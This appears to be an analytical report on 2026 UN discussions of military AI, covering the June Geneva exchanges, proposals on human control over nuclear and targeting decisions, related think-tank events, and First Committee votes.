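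Their complaint is somewhat relevant to nuclear command. Mexico's own resolution firmly demands human control, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom neither opposed resolution 80/58 nor abstained on it, so a clear sentence on human control in that text would have had more nuclear-armed states behind it, though it might also have driven some of them away.

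### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 in Tempus, a conference building at the UN's Geneva headquarters. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that governments and non-governmental organisations attended, and that officials and academics briefed them on how armed forces use AI. The United States was among the countries that stayed away.

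The absence of the United States was awkward because American operations supplied one of the main examples, and it was not there to describe its safeguards or dispute what others said about them. The speakers discussed automatic targeting systems such as Maven, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. They also discussed decision-support software, which recommends courses of action to commanders.

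Many participants argued that such tools speed up combat decisions and leave less time for informed human judgement. They feared that this, together with errors and malfunctions, would kill more civilians and make unintended escalation more likely. Some also doubted that armed forces could comply with humanitarian law while using the tools this way.

Most of the discussion concerned conventional operations. Some participants warned that AI in nuclear command could cause escalation, and many insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower standard than the one in Mexico's resolution.

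The discussion of conventional weapons was still relevant to nuclear war, because the border crisis that Pakistan had described to the Secretary-General the year before involved targeting software and faster decisions.

Klare does not mention biological or chemical weapons. His article is short, so a delegate may have raised them briefly, and UNODA's factual summary would be better evidence of how much attention each subject received. But an arms control journal would probably have reported it if these weapons had been a major theme. The mandate allowed delegates to raise them, but doing so would have meant changing the subject, because the experts had come to talk about armed forces.

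### Pledges or a ban

The proposals for what to do next ranged from mild to drastic:

- **Information exchanges.** Governments would tell one another about their policies or practices.
- **A voluntary pledge.** States would promise to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people.
- **A binding ban.** A legal instrument would prohibit the use of AI in targeting systems.

The pledge would go further than existing promises on nuclear weapons. A decision to launch a nuclear missile is a decision to kill, and excluding AI from that decision could mean excluding software that only advises. But the pledge would also apply to ordinary air strikes, and armed forces that already rely on targeting software are unlikely to give it up voluntarily.

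A ban on AI in targeting would only partly cover nuclear forces. It could stop a state from using AI to revise its nuclear target lists, but not from using it to judge whether a missile attack was under way, the step where a false alarm would begin. None of the three proposals would address a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen.

Russia was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measure, in Klare's words, and the participants reached no consensus. Russia had voted against holding the meeting and questioned its value, but still attended and argued its case. The United States could have done the same but did not attend. A government that fears a global regime would have had more chance of preventing one by attending, though its presence would also have given the talks some authority.

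The participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Song Si-Jin, a South Korean ambassador, proposed that states use the following months to consider what the General Assembly should do in the autumn.

Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, saw a chance to bring the scattered discussions together in one permanent forum. Both work at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a training and research foundation. They expected the "patchwork of existing initiatives" and the great powers' reluctance to develop norms together to be obstacles.

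A single forum would help small delegations, which now have to follow an expert group in Geneva, the Disarmament Commission, the First Committee and a series of summits. Getting the great powers to cooperate would be harder, because Russia could block any binding measure if the forum worked by consensus, and the United States could continue to stay away if it worked by majority vote. States did agree to keep talking, but the agreement did not require any of them to change its position.

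### Nuclear risk at the start of the 2026 session

On 14 October 2026, Sweden and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a side event in New York for First Committee delegates on how military AI could affect the risk of nuclear escalation. According to SIPRI (2026), the panel used scenarios in which a crisis spreads from one field of warfare to another, such as from space to nuclear forces. The speakers, who included Chris King, head of the weapons of mass destruction branch at the UN disarmament office, discussed which uses of AI matter most and whether states need new measures to reduce the risk or can adapt existing ones.

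The framing was close to Pakistan's and emphasised the indirect effects of military AI in general. SIPRI helped organise two other events that month, one on nuclear weapons and space and one on the military AI industry. None of the three events was about biological or chemical weapons, whereas five disarmament agencies had discussed AI and all weapons of mass destruction together at a side event in 2024.

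A week later UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a forum on military AI. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, the institute's head, warned that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", including in the nuclear field. He said AI was entering so many areas, from early warning to reconnaissance, that it was hard to tell when people would lose control. He was vague about what the forum would do.

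The forum belongs to a centre on AI, peace and security that UNIDIR had opened that summer with money from all five recognised nuclear powers. The American funding is consistent with the opposition to UN governance of AI that the United States had expressed in the First Committee a year before, because a research institute cannot adopt resolutions or convene treaty talks. Geiss also mentioned a September proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI dangers, which is the sort of arrangement outside the UN that the American delegate had said the United States would welcome.

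UNIDIR started another project on the misuse of AI by armed groups, which Geiss said were already using AI for planning, operations and logistics. The project is closer to the concern about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction than anything reported from the June exchanges, but his reported remarks do not mention such weapons. The project is research and is not based on a decision by states.

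### What the Committee did with each text

The table compares the Committee's results in 2025 with those of autumn 2026.

| Text | Committee in 2025 | Committee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 166–5–5 | Result not found |
| AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | Result not found |
| Science and technology | Without a vote | Result not found |
| New types of weapons of mass destruction | No draft | Result not found |
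| Lethal autonomous weapons systems | 156–5–8 | 163 in favour, other figures not found |
| Peaceful uses (China) | No draft | Approved by vote, figures not found |

For four of the six texts no 2026 result could be found, which is no evidence that any of them failed or that its sponsors withdrew it. (The divided AI vote of November 2026 was the Second Committee's, on the Russian draft.)

The figure for autonomous weapons comes from the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The increase of seven from the previous year's 156 may not mean that support has recovered, because attendance alone can produce a difference of that size. The 2025 text gained eight votes in less than four weeks between the Committee and the Plenary, where it passed by 164–6–7. Support in the Committee has stayed between 156 and 164 since the first of these resolutions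 in 2023.

Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a plan to develop regulations by 2028. About 100 countries backed the plan, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States had now joined these talks, at least to object. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that there was no firm commitment to restrain the weapons and that Russia's opposition had weakened the result. Russia had taken the same position on military AI as a whole in June.

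China's resolution on peaceful uses returned on schedule after a year's break. The Committee approved it on 31 October Beijing time, which was probably still 30 October in New York. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said the text called for a stronger UN role and defended developing countries' right to use science and technology peacefully. It also urged states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. These points resemble the 2024 version, and her outline does not mention AI. She claimed broad international support, but this cannot be judged without the vote count.

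Western objections to such texts had become sharper by then. When the Committee adopted India's science and technology resolution in 2025, which mentioned rights to technology, France said on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons give no state a right to obtain sensitive technology from another. This is a fair reading of the treaties, but it does not address China's complaint about refused sales. The three governments did not block India's text, so it still passed by consensus that year.

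Each of the remaining texts had a reason to come before the Committee in 2026. Mexico's resolution had put AI in nuclear command on the agenda. India has submitted its resolution every year since 2017. The resolution on new types of weapons of mass destruction comes up every three years and was due again. On military AI in general, the Committee had UNODA's summary and South Korea's request for follow-up steps to consider.

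The decision on that follow-up will matter more than another large majority. A new round of exchanges would only continue the discussion, while a standing working group would be closer to the process the Secretary-General recommended in 2025. The American position on AI is also uncertain. The United States cast the only vote against the small arms text on 29 October 2026, so its dislike of First Committee resolutions had evidently not faded, but its vote on AI cannot be inferred from that.

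No Plenary result on any of the six texts could be found by early December either. In 2025 the Plenary voted on 1 December. In 2024 it postponed the military AI resolution until 24 December for a review of its costs, and a text that funds more meetings could be delayed as long.
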